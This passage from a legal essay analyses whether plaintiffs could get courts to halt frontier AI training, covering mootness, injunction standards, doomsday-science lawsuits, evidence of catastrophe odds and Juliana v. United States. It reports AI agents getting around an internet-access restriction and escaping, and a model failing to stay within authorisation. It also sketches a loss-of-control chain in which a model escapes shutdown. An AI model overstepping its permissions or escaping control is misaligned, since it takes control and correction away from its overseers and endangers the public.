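The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued because the government had put him on the No Fly List. The government took him off it three years later and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". A unanimous Court held that his case could continue. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that the government had not said why it listed Fikre, so it might list him again if he did the same things. He added that private defendants bear the same burden of showing that they will not resume the conduct they were sued over. Otherwise,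 a defendant could stop when sued, win a dismissal and then start again.

A firm enough promise can end a case. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike sued a smaller company over the design of that company's shoes. Nike later promised, unconditionally and irrevocably, not to sue over those shoes or similar ones, and the Court found the dispute moot.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much weaker than Nike's promise. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some uses of its models and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 20 September, it again paused training of its most capable models when an agent got around a restriction on internet access. It cited this pause in its response to Florida's motion for an injunction.

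The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October. Florida had filed its motion three days earlier. OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, so for about three weeks a judge who relied on public statements could have thought there was no training to stop. OpenAI had said all along that it would resume once it had better safeguards, so it did not mislead anyone about its plans. But a defendant that plans to resume can hardly meet the test in *Fikre*.

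OpenAI said it would not restart the training run involved in the September incident, although it did not rule out further pauses, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. A claim limited to that run is probably moot, but a claim about how OpenAI trains its models is not.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in late September, is harder to classify. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", Bloomberg reported. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A plaintiff who had sued to block GPT-6.1 could cite *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), in which a city repealed the ordinance builders were challenging and passed a similar one. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the new ordinance disadvantaged the builders in the same basic way. OpenAI would answer that it held GPT-6.1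 back to fix the problem. If GPT-6.2 does stay within its authorisation, releasing it does not repeat the conduct the plaintiff objected to.

Courts also make an exception for harms that are capable of repetition yet evade review. The conduct must end too quickly for a court to finish the case, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016), the Court considered two years too short for full review of a government contract, so a training run of a few months easily meets the first requirement. The resident could also expect another run, but the company would argue that each model has different abilities and safeguards. In response, she could cite *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), in which the Court did not require the next dispute to match the last in every detail.

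Neither exception allows a court to hear a suit that was premature when the plaintiff filed it. So if training pauses, someone who sued the day before can probably continue her case, but someone with the same fear who sues the day after must first show that training is about to resume.

### When the company says the model is dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, sets capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models reached "Critical", the highest level, in cybersecurity. Astra also became OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up developing new AI.

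Such a declaration helps the resident because the company has settled one of the disputed facts. She does not have to wait for a hacking test if OpenAI has already announced the result. The declaration also gives her a date on which to file. The 7 August finding was more tentative, since OpenAI said only that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have crossed the threshold.

But a threshold measures what a model can do, not what it is likely to do. The declaration also triggers safeguards, so the company can use it as evidence of care. For example, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and said its monitoring generally added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A declaration about hacking is also weak evidence of an extinction risk, so the judge could find a dispute over cyberattacks ripe and still consider extinction too remote.

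A company's declaration that its model has crossed a threshold has no legal force of its own. The drug makers in *Abbott* faced penalties if they ignored the agency's rule, but OpenAI wrote its own thresholds and can rewrite them. If judges treated every declaration as permission to sue, companies would have a reason to set their thresholds higher or test less. Judges would do better to treat a declaration as strong evidence on the facts it covers, alongside incidents and the company's record of containing its models.

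### Likely, not merely possible

Even a plaintiff with a ripe claim may not get an order before the model is finished. To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, she must show under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) that she is likely to win the case, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest.

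*Winter* concerned naval exercises off southern California. Environmentalists said that the Navy's sonar injured whales, and a trial judge ordered the Navy to turn the sonar off when marine mammals came within 2,200 yards. The Ninth Circuit thought a possibility of irreparable harm could justify such an order if the plaintiffs had a strong case. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too lenient. It then lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, mainly because it gave more weight to realistic training for war than to possible harm to the whales.

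This test is harder for the resident to meet than the standing test. A 10% chance of death might count as a substantial risk, but few judges would call the death likely. The harm must also be likely to happen before the court can decide the whole case, so she cannot rely on a disaster she expects in ten years. Her best answer is that the irreversible step may come much earlier than the deaths. If a model copies itself to computers outside the company during training, a court order against the company after trial will not restore control of the model.

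The Ninth Circuit still lets a plaintiff with a weaker legal case obtain an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in her favour, but under *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011) she must also show that irreparable harm is likely. California's own courts are more flexible. Under *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. If the nonprofits in San Francisco ask for a preliminary injunction, they can argue that the size of the possible loss should count even though its probability is in dispute.

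## How courts weigh causation and disputed odds of catastrophe

Lawyers also disagree about proof. A judge willing to act before a disaster must still decide how likely it is and whether the defendant would cause it. The closest precedents are suits against scientific projects that the plaintiffs said could kill huge numbers of people or destroy the planet.

### Plutonium on the way to Saturn

In October 1997, NASA was about to launch the Cassini probe, which carried 72.3 pounds of plutonium-238 for power. The probe was to fly less than 500 miles above Earth in August 1999 to gain speed for the trip to Saturn. Critics feared that a small error would send it into the atmosphere, where it would burn up and scatter plutonium dust. Thin clothing stops the plutonium's radiation, but inhaling the dust can cause cancer.

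NASA put the chance of such an accident at less than one in a million and predicted about 5,000 extra cancer deaths if it happened. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), by the law professor Eric Johnson, collects critics' estimates ranging from 200,000 to 40 million deaths. At odds of one in a million, the expected toll is 0.005 deaths on NASA's figure and 40 on the highest estimate. Two experts who agreed on the chance of an accident could therefore differ by a factor of 8,000 on the expected number of deaths.

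Two activist groups sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii six days before NASA's planned launch. In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), Judge David Ezra refused to stop it. He found that NASA had studied the dangers as environmental law required, and said he could not "second guess" its expertise. But when he compared the harm to each side, he did weigh NASA's own odds of cancer deaths, one in 100,000 for a launch pad accident and one in a million for a re-entry, against $1 million a day in costs, lost science and the danger of leaving a fuelled rocket on its pad. The plaintiffs had offered mostly general research on plutonium and complaints about earlier missions.

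The plaintiffs returned days later with news that a grand jury had brought charges over substandard parts from a NASA supplier. Ezra wrote that this "would be a different case" if NASA had not shown that it had spent two years testing and replacing those parts. He was willing to examine how carefully NASA had managed a known problem, though he would not judge its physics.

Cassini passed Earth safely. Johnson notes that NASA had put the chance of a software error causing an accident at three in a trillion. Weeks after the fly-by, NASA lost a different probe at Mars because some software used English units instead of metric ones.

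Causation can be hard to prove even after the harm has occurred. In 1964, a satellite carrying 2.2 pounds of plutonium-238 burned up, and the plutonium spread around the world. Johnson scales down NASA's Cassini prediction to estimate that the accident caused about 152 cancer deaths. Nobody can tell those cancers from others, so no victim could have proved that the plutonium caused hers.

### Colliders and the end of the Earth

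The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started up, some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a speck of a hypothetical kind of matter. If strangelets exist and have certain unlikely properties, one could convert all the matter it touched into more of the same and, perhaps years later, reduce the Earth to a dense ball about 100 metres across.

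Brookhaven asked four physicists to examine the danger in 1999. They reasoned that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Under one of their models, the risk was at most about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". The real risk could have been zero, but at that upper limit, Johnson calculates, the expected loss would be more than 700,000 lives. American regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected, the panel dropped the word "comfortable" and revised the limit to one in 100,000.

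Walter Wagner sued over RHIC in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000, but neither court assessed the risk. In San Francisco, the government claimed immunity from suit, but the court never ruled on that defence. The New York court dismissed the second case because he had already filed a similar one.

Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, sued again in 2008 with the Spanish science writer Luis Sancho, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* recounts. They wanted to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN was about to start up on the Swiss-French border. They feared that it would create a strangelet, or a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole) that would set off a runaway reaction. CERN's safety group gave no odds but concluded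 that there was "no basis for any concerns".

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider without reaching the science. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), but she found no major federal action because the United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. Gillmor acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but said Congress had not passed NEPA to bring their debate into federal court.

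According to Tan, an editor at a Michigan law review, the government had also argued that the injury was not personal to Sancho, because the collider could harm him only by destroying the whole world. Physicists including two Nobel prize winners supported the government on appeal. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which wrote their brief, argued that the claim was speculative and that withdrawing American funding would not stop the project.

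In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges ruled against Wagner in a short opinion that sets no precedent. They held that he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and that a speculative fear is not an injury, but they did not adopt the argument about the whole world. They also found no causation, because CERN ran the collider and Wagner had never properly served it with the suit. An order against the American government would have changed nothing. Someone suing an AI developer avoids that problem, because the developer runs the training.

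European courts also rejected challenges to the collider. Opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order in August 2008, and it refused within days. In 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint that Germany should act against the experiments, and it gave fuller reasons. It held that the complainant had to explain how the experiments could cause the feared harm, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

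Ezra was therefore the only judge in these cases to put the odds on the scales, and he used the defendant's numbers.

### Judging the people who assess the risk

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, predicted that courts would face more doomsday suits and listed intelligent machines among the possible causes. He thinks judges can handle these suits without deciding who is right about the physics, by asking how likely it is that the people vouching for a project's safety are wrong. He proposes that judges examine whether the underlying theory may be defective, whether the scientific work contains mistakes, whether the people involved were credulous or neglectful, and whether they were biased or under pressure.

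A judge can find some flaws in a risk assessment without understanding the physics, as the safety reviews of Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) show. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, pointed out that every member of Brookhaven's panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for his own research. Another team, at CERN, wrote that it was safe to run RHIC "for 500 million years", but its analysis had shown only that the chance of disaster in any one year was at most one in 500 million. At that limit, the chance of disaster over the whole period would be 63%.

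Johnson also argues that scientists can take a gamble that makes sense for them but is bad for everyone else. They would die in a disaster too, but they get the careers and discoveries, while billions of others bear almost all of the risk. He cites *Harris Stanley Coal & Land v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946) as authority for early action. In that case, an appeals court stopped a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up the ground under a railway, even though the judges accepted that "the odds are against" a derailment. Both sides were private companies, so a plaintiff in an AI case could cite it.

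Much of this applies to AI developers. Their employees often own shares in the company whose models they test. OpenAI writes its own danger thresholds, and outside evaluators found weaknesses in its monitoring. The Raines allege that it squeezed months of safety testing into a week. A judge could compare a company's predictions about containing its agents with what the agents then did.

Discrediting a safety assessment does not prove danger, which seriously limits this method. Johnson himself says the errors in the collider papers do not make a catastrophe likely. If a judge had thrown out both papers, Wagner, who had the burden of proof, would still have had no evidence that strangelets exist. The Nevada resident would have a somewhat stronger case because AI agents have already escaped.

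Johnson was also writing about insiders who said that everything was fine. AI executives often say the opposite, so a judge would have to be sceptical of alarm as well. An executive may benefit if his product sounds powerful, and a safety researcher's career may depend on the danger. A warning that costs the company money, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra needed expensive safeguards, deserves more weight.

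### When a statute says "endanger"

Federal courts have accepted disputed odds of harm more readily when a statute required them to. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the federal government and three states sued a company that was dumping 67,000 tons of iron ore waste into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres that had reached Duluth's drinking water. Asbestos causes cancer in workers who inhale it, but nobody knew whether swallowing these fibres was dangerous. The trial judge closed the plant, which employed about 3,000 people. Within days, the Eighth Circuit let the plant reopen while the court considered the case.

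The appeals court found that harm was not more likely than not, which would have defeated an ordinary suit for damages. But the water pollution law then in force covered discharges "endangering" health, and the judges held that a reasonable medical concern was enough. Because the danger was uncertain and not immediate, they gave the company time to move its waste onto land, which it did in 1980. A pathologist whom the trial judge had appointed as a neutral witness also helped them, and a judge in an AI case could appoint a neutral expert too.

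A year later, the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Manufacturers objected that the agency had not proved that lead from cars harmed anyone. The court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger health. The EPA could regulate lead in petrol even though people also took in lead from food and paint.

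The judges disagreed about how deeply to examine the science. Judge David Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for judges without technical training to review scientific evidence, and wanted them to focus on whether the agency had followed a sound procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal answered that judges had to learn enough to do their job. Johnson's approach is close to Bazelon's, except that Johnson would let a judge stop the project.

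No federal statute directs courts to consider whether an AI model endangers the public, so the resident would have to persuade a judge to weigh the severity of the threatened harm under the common law, as Justice Ryan proposed in the Wilsonville landfill case. She would also have no expert agency's judgment to rely on, like the one the D.C. Circuit upheld in *Ethyl*.

### What the published odds measure

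Plaintiffs can choose from many estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. CBS News reports that an Anthropic employee recently put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at 10%.

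| Who | Odds | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | AI development going "really, really badly" |
| Anthropic employee, 2026 | 10% | AI killing everyone |

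All of these figures are about AI in general, but a lawsuit is about particular companies. Suppose the total risk is 10% and five developers will each train ten dangerous models, all equally risky and independent of one another. The risk from any one model is then about 0.2%, or one in 475, so a plaintiff who wants to stop a single training run cannot cite 10% as the risk from that run.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, gives no percentage for the odds of catastrophe. It concluded that current systems could not yet cause a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and that models had become better at telling a test from real use. The report is probably more useful in court than any of the numbers, because it describes observations that a witness could explain and a lawyer could challenge.

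### Admissions and guesses

A company's own statements can be easier to admit as evidence than an expert's. Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. The federal rules exempt an opposing party's own statements, including those made by anyone the company authorised to speak and by current employees about their work. The speaker does not need to be an expert or have firsthand knowledge. In California, an employee's statement qualifies only if the company authorised the employee to speak for it on that subject.

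Amodei's 25% estimate would therefore almost certainly be usable against Anthropic, but not against Meta. Sam Altman made his 2015 prediction before OpenAI existed, so it may be usable only against Altman himself, whom Florida has sued. The employee's 10% estimate might be admissible in federal court but not in state court in San Francisco. In either court, a public warning that a researcher makes after resigning would not count as the company's statement.

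A company can contradict an admission of this kind or explain it away, so the admission is not conclusive. Anthropic could say that Amodei was guessing. Lawyers write the risk section of an investor filing to protect the company from shareholder suits, so it lists remote dangers beside likely ones. The statements are better evidence of what the companies knew. The San Francisco complaint uses them this way when it alleges that the defendants "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems".

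The plaintiff will need an expert witness to prove how large the risk is. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires her to show that the testimony probably rests on enough data and a reliable method. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a judge can consider whether the method has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and its error rate. A researcher who estimates the risk at 10% from personal judgment can't give an error rate for that method. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may reject an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

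California's courts have a similar rule. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed up to $1.2 billion in lost profits because its expert thought it could have become a world leader. The state's Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that the expert's opinion was speculation. An AI company would argue that a forecast of extinction is speculation too.

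A statistician could reliably testify that half of the researchers who answered a survey put the odds of catastrophe at 5% or more, but that would prove only what those researchers believe, not the odds themselves. The survey may still help show that a careful company would have taken the danger seriously. An expert's testimony would be easier to defend if it described how often agents have escaped, what they did and which safeguards failed, and left the judge to decide whether the risk was unreasonable.

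### Two routes to a catastrophe

The expert would also have to explain how a model could kill the plaintiff. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, says most discussion of extinction is vague about the steps, and proposes mapping each step from the initial hazard to the harm. The table does this in simplified form for the two dangers the resident might allege.

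| Step | Misuse by a terrorist | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company trains a model that can help design a deadly virus. | The company trains a model that pursues aims nobody intended. |
| 2 | A terrorist gets past the safeguards or steals the model. | Tests miss the problem, or the company runs the model anyway. |
| 3 | The model gives him help he could not have found elsewhere. | The model escapes to computers where nobody can shut it down. |
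| 4 | He makes the virus and releases it. | It gains the means to kill on a large scale. |
| 5 | The virus kills the plaintiff. | Nobody stops it, and the plaintiff dies. |

In the misuse case, a court would probably treat the terrorist's crime, rather than the company's conduct, as the legal cause of the harm. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the makers of the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the Tenth Circuit held that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the deaths and that the makers could not have foreseen it. But a defendant can sometimes be liable despite another person's crime. In 2003, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let victims of the September 11 attacks sue the airlines and Boeing, because airport security and cockpit doors exist partly to stop hijackers. An AI company that tests its models for help with biological weapons has likewise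 foreseen the crime. It would do better to dispute step 3 by arguing that the terrorist could have found the same information in a library.

Government assessors have studied this kind of chain before. When the Energy Department reviewed its planned laboratory at Livermore, it considered an attack on the building, theft of a pathogen by an outsider, and theft by an insider, according to ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). The Ninth Circuit accepted that review without having to find any of the three likely.

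The loss-of-control chain involves no criminal. The company built the model and was running it, so the early steps are easier to trace. Common-law judges have long held people responsible for dangerous things that escape from their land. The chain is weakest between steps 3 and 4, because no escaped AI agent is known to have gained the means to kill on a large scale. A judge who applied the German court's test would want at least a plausible account of how one could.

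### Five companies and one catastrophe

Even if the resident can show every step that would lead to the disaster, the resident may not be able to identify the right defendant. If five companies are building similar models, the resident cannot know which of them would cause the disaster, and each can argue that one of the others probably would.

California allows some plaintiffs to sue even when they cannot identify which company made the product that they say injured them. Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother took during pregnancy. About 200 companies had sold DES, and Sindell could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the state's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would be liable in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not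 made those pills.

That rule divides damages for an injury that has already happened. The resident has not been injured yet, so there are no damages to divide, and a judge cannot order a company with 20% of the market to prevent 20% of a catastrophe. Every manufacturer also made DES to the same formula, while AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. Market share would be a poor measure of the danger because the riskiest model may be one that a company uses only internally and that therefore has no customers.

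An older California case, *People v. Gold Run Ditch & Mining Co.* (1884), is more helpful. The state sued one of many companies that were washing mining debris into the American River. The company blamed the others, but the court ordered it to stop, reasoning that a judge may act against everyone who contributes to a public nuisance, together or one at a time. The comparison with AI is limited, because every load of gravel made the flooding worse, whereas a single AI model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

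Stopping one developer can reduce the danger even if others continue. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Stopping one developer lowers that chance to about 7.8%. But if all five developers' models share the same hidden flaw, the risks are not independent, and stopping one developer may barely reduce the danger. A plaintiff who sues a single developer therefore needs evidence of how that developer's models differ from its rivals', and most of that evidence is in the companies' own files.

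## What a court could order: Juliana v. United States

A plaintiff who proves that a danger is real still has to ask for an order that a judge can give. That was the problem in *Juliana v. United States*, a climate case that lasted nearly ten years and never reached trial.

### The request for a national plan

Twenty-one young people aged 8 to 19 sued the federal government in Oregon in August 2015. An environmental group joined them, and the climate scientist James Hansen acted as guardian for future generations. They said the government had known for about fifty years that fossil fuels were dangerous, yet kept promoting them with leases, permits and tax breaks.

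Most of the plaintiffs' claims rested on the Constitution. They argued that the government was depriving them of life, liberty and property without due process and was discriminating against the young. They also relied on the public trust doctrine, which they said obliged the federal government to protect the atmosphere. They asked the court to order the government to write a plan to "phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess atmospheric CO2".

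Judge Ann Aiken let the case go ahead in November 2016 and recognised a constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". She also accepted a second theory, that the government may have created the danger by failing to regulate private polluters. Anyone suing the government over AI would want to use that theory, because private companies train the models. The appeal courts never ruled on either theory in this case.

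The government tried repeatedly to stop the suit. In July 2018, the Supreme Court declined to halt it but called the breadth of the claims "striking". That October, Chief Justice Roberts paused the trial ten days before it was due to start. The full Court later lifted the pause, but Judge Aiken reluctantly allowed the government to appeal before any trial.

### The two parts of redressability

In the Ninth Circuit's *Juliana v. United States* (2020), two of the three judges ordered the district court to dismiss the case. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for them, first agreed with the plaintiffs on injury and causation, where most suits of this kind fail. Water shortages had forced one plaintiff to leave her home on the Navajo Reservation, and floods had repeatedly driven another from his house on the coast. These injuries were concrete and personal, so it did not matter that climate change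 affects everyone. Hurwitz also accepted causation at that stage. The United States had produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters.

The remaining issue was redressability, which in the Ninth Circuit requires a plaintiff to show that the order she wants is substantially likely to redress her injury and that the court has the power to issue it.

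Hurwitz doubted that the young people met the first requirement. A declaration that the government was violating the Constitution might comfort them, but it would not reduce emissions by itself. An order ending the leases and subsidies would not be enough either. Their own experts said only transforming the energy system would work, and many of the emissions had come from other countries or earlier decades. But he did not decide the case on this point.

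Judge Hurwitz ruled that a court lacked the power to order the climate plan the plaintiffs wanted. He reasoned that any effective plan would require policy choices, such as how much to spend on public transport and how quickly to switch to renewable energy. The plaintiffs replied that a judge could order the government to write a plan and leave those choices to the government. Hurwitz answered that the judge would then have to decide whether the plan was good enough and supervise it for many decades. The plaintiffs' experts had suggested a target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, when the level was over 410, but he thought they had not explained how a court could achieve it.

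One passage in the majority opinion is more worrying for the Nevada resident than the holding. Hurwitz wrote that an injury from the end of the Republic "would be felt by all citizens equally", and so would not be particular enough for standing. An AI company would certainly quote this against someone who feared extinction. But the outcome did not depend on it, and it fits badly with his earlier point that the number of people injured doesn't matter. He was probably thinking of the loss of a system of government, which does not injure a citizen in the way her own death would.

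### Judge Staton's dissent

Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government's behaviour to shutting down the country's only defences while an asteroid approached. She thought the majority had misunderstood the injury, because the plaintiffs claimed a right to be free only from climate change beyond the point of no return, not from all climate change. She wrote that "not just its magnitude, but its irreversibility" set this harm apart. The country could still end legal school segregation 91 years after the Emancipation Proclamation, but it could not reverse this harm after a similar delay. Each reduction in emissions matters more near the point of no return, so she would have accepted an order that only postponed the disaster.

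Staton based the plaintiffs' right on what she called the perpetuity principle, that the Constitution does not allow the nation's "willful destruction". Abraham Lincoln had made a similar argument against secession in 1861. Staton also thought courts could supervise a large change. They had overseen school desegregation for decades, and in *Brown v. Plata* (2011) the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to reduce prison overcrowding.

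Judge Hurwitz objected that Judge Staton's dissent offered no way to measure how much climate change would destroy the nation, or how much delay in climate change would count as relief.

The perpetuity principle would not help the Nevada resident much. Staton limited it to threats that the government at least partly created, and the government does not train the leading AI models. Staton's argument about irreversible harm is more useful because it applies to any defendant. If people could permanently lose control of a model, a delay that gave them time to prevent that loss would be valuable even if it achieved nothing else.

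### The end of the case

The plaintiffs next proposed a complaint that asked for a declaration rather than a plan, and Aiken allowed it in June 2023. They had pointed to *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that even a token sum in damages can redress an injury (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2024). The Ninth Circuit (2024) answered that damages concern a past wrong, whereas the plaintiffs wanted protection from a future one. On 1 May 2024, it ordered Aiken to dismiss the case without allowing another amendment.

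The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to revive the suit. Acting Solicitor General Sarah Harris argued that the suit was "far beyond the type of matter traditionally resolved by American courts", according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Refuses to Revive Youths’ Climate-Change Lawsuit* (2025). The justices declined to hear the case on 24 March 2025. The Justice Department said it had defended the case under three presidential administrations.

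The refusal was not a ruling on the merits. The 2020 decision still binds federal judges in the Ninth Circuit, including those in California and Nevada, but not judges elsewhere. Hayes and Peltz argued in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit’s Juliana Decision* (2020) that it left later plaintiffs a way forward, because the majority said in a footnote that the case was not a political question. Hayes and Peltz wrote that the opposite conclusion would have closed the Ninth Circuit to constitutional climate claims altogether.

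### *Lighthiser* and the order to stop

In May 2025, Our Children's Trust, the group behind *Juliana*, made a smaller request. In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people challenged three executive orders in which President Trump promoted fossil fuels. They asked a federal judge in Montana to stop the government from carrying out the orders, rather than to make it produce a plan. Judge Dana Christensen heard two days of testimony and found overwhelming evidence that the climate was changing, but he reluctantly dismissed the case in October.

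The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in *Lighthiser v. Trump* in June 2026. The three judges reasoned that blocking the executive orders might not reduce emissions, because agencies could take the same steps under other laws. They also rejected the argument that a court order to stop is easier to supervise than one to write a plan. A judge would have to decide whether each new lease, permit or staff cut carried out the executive orders, and what to do if an official had several reasons for a decision. Christensen had predicted that he and the parties would be holding hearings for the rest of their lives.

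*Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (Our Children's Trust, 2026) replies that the plaintiffs wanted a court to review the executive orders, not to manage energy policy. On 10 August, the full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to Public Justice (2026), which also represents the plaintiffs.

The *Lighthiser* decision does not bind later courts because the judges chose not to publish it as precedent, but it relies on *G.B. v. EPA*, a published decision from April 2026. In that case, young people challenged the government's practice of discounting, which gives less weight to harms further in the future. The Ninth Circuit found that they lacked standing and did not decide whether the practice was lawful, as Adler (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*.

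### Why *Held v. Montana* succeeded

Young climate plaintiffs have done better under Montana's 1972 constitution, which gives people a right to "a clean and healthful environment" and requires the state to maintain one for present and future generations. But a state law barred agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. Sixteen young people sued in 2020. After a trial, Judge Kathy Seeley struck the law down in August 2023, and Montana's Supreme Court upheld her ruling in December 2024 by six votes to one.

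The plaintiffs in *Juliana* had to persuade judges that the US Constitution contains an unwritten right to a stable climate, while the plaintiffs in *Held* could rely on the text of Montana's constitution. That text also helped them on redressability. Montana argued that its emissions were too small to affect the climate, but the court held that the state had to respect its residents' right whatever the rest of the world did. The remedy was also simple, because the court could strike down a statute as unconstitutional without having to supervise the state's energy policy.

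The young people in *Held* had also asked for a court-ordered plan, but Seeley dismissed that request in 2021, partly because she thought it went beyond her power. *Held* therefore does not show that a state court would grant what the Ninth Circuit refused. Hawaii came closer in June 2024, when it settled a suit by 13 young people by agreeing to plan for zero emissions from transport by 2045 under court supervision. A judge can supervise that plan more easily because the state agreed to write it.

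No state constitution mentions catastrophic AI risk. California's constitution lists "pursuing and obtaining safety" among people's rights but does not require the state to provide it, so a judge there would have a weaker textual basis for a ruling than in Montana. The best AI parallel to *Held* would be a challenge to a state law that barred agencies from considering AI safety when they approve a data centre.

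### Three possible orders

The Nevada resident could ask a court to stop training at one company or at every frontier developer in the United States, or to make the federal government write a plan.

| Order | Who must obey | Who remains free to continue |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops training | That company | Every other developer |
| All US frontier developers stop | Each developer she has sued | Developers abroad and new US companies |
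| The government writes a plan | The agencies she has sued | All developers, until officials carry out the plan |

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the defendants, their staff and people who knowingly act with them. A plaintiff who wants the whole American industry to stop must therefore sue every frontier developer and go back to court when a new one appears.

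An order against one company might not reduce the risk because, as Judge Otake pointed out in *Hunt*, its rivals would be free to carry on. If the company is a year ahead of everyone else, stopping it could delay the most dangerous model by up to a year, but if it is behind, the order may achieve nothing. The company would also argue that the order could make the resident less safe by giving the lead to a more careless developer.

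Stopping all the American developers would probably delay the harm longer. Foreign developers that learn from American models might slow down too, although others might speed up to take the lead. The resident would need evidence of how far behind the foreign developers are.

A government plan could in principle do the most, since the government can regulate every developer in the country and negotiate with other countries. But a court cannot readily order the government to negotiate. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued to make the United States negotiate on nuclear disarmament, as a treaty requires. The Ninth Circuit refused to hear the claim in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017), a decision Hurwitz cited in *Juliana*.

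**Is a partial reduction enough?** The Supreme Court held in *Larson v. Valente* (1982) that a plaintiff need not show that a ruling would cure all her injuries. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge California's car emission rules and reasoned that even one dollar of extra revenue would count as redress. These cases and *Massachusetts v. EPA* help the resident, but the *Juliana* majority refused to treat merely postponing harm as redress.

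Suppose, to take an invented figure, that once AI reaches a certain level, it has a 2% chance each year of killing everyone. If it reaches that level today, the resident's risk over the next ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. The table shows how much a delay would reduce that risk.

| Delay | Risk of death from AI over ten years |
|---|---|
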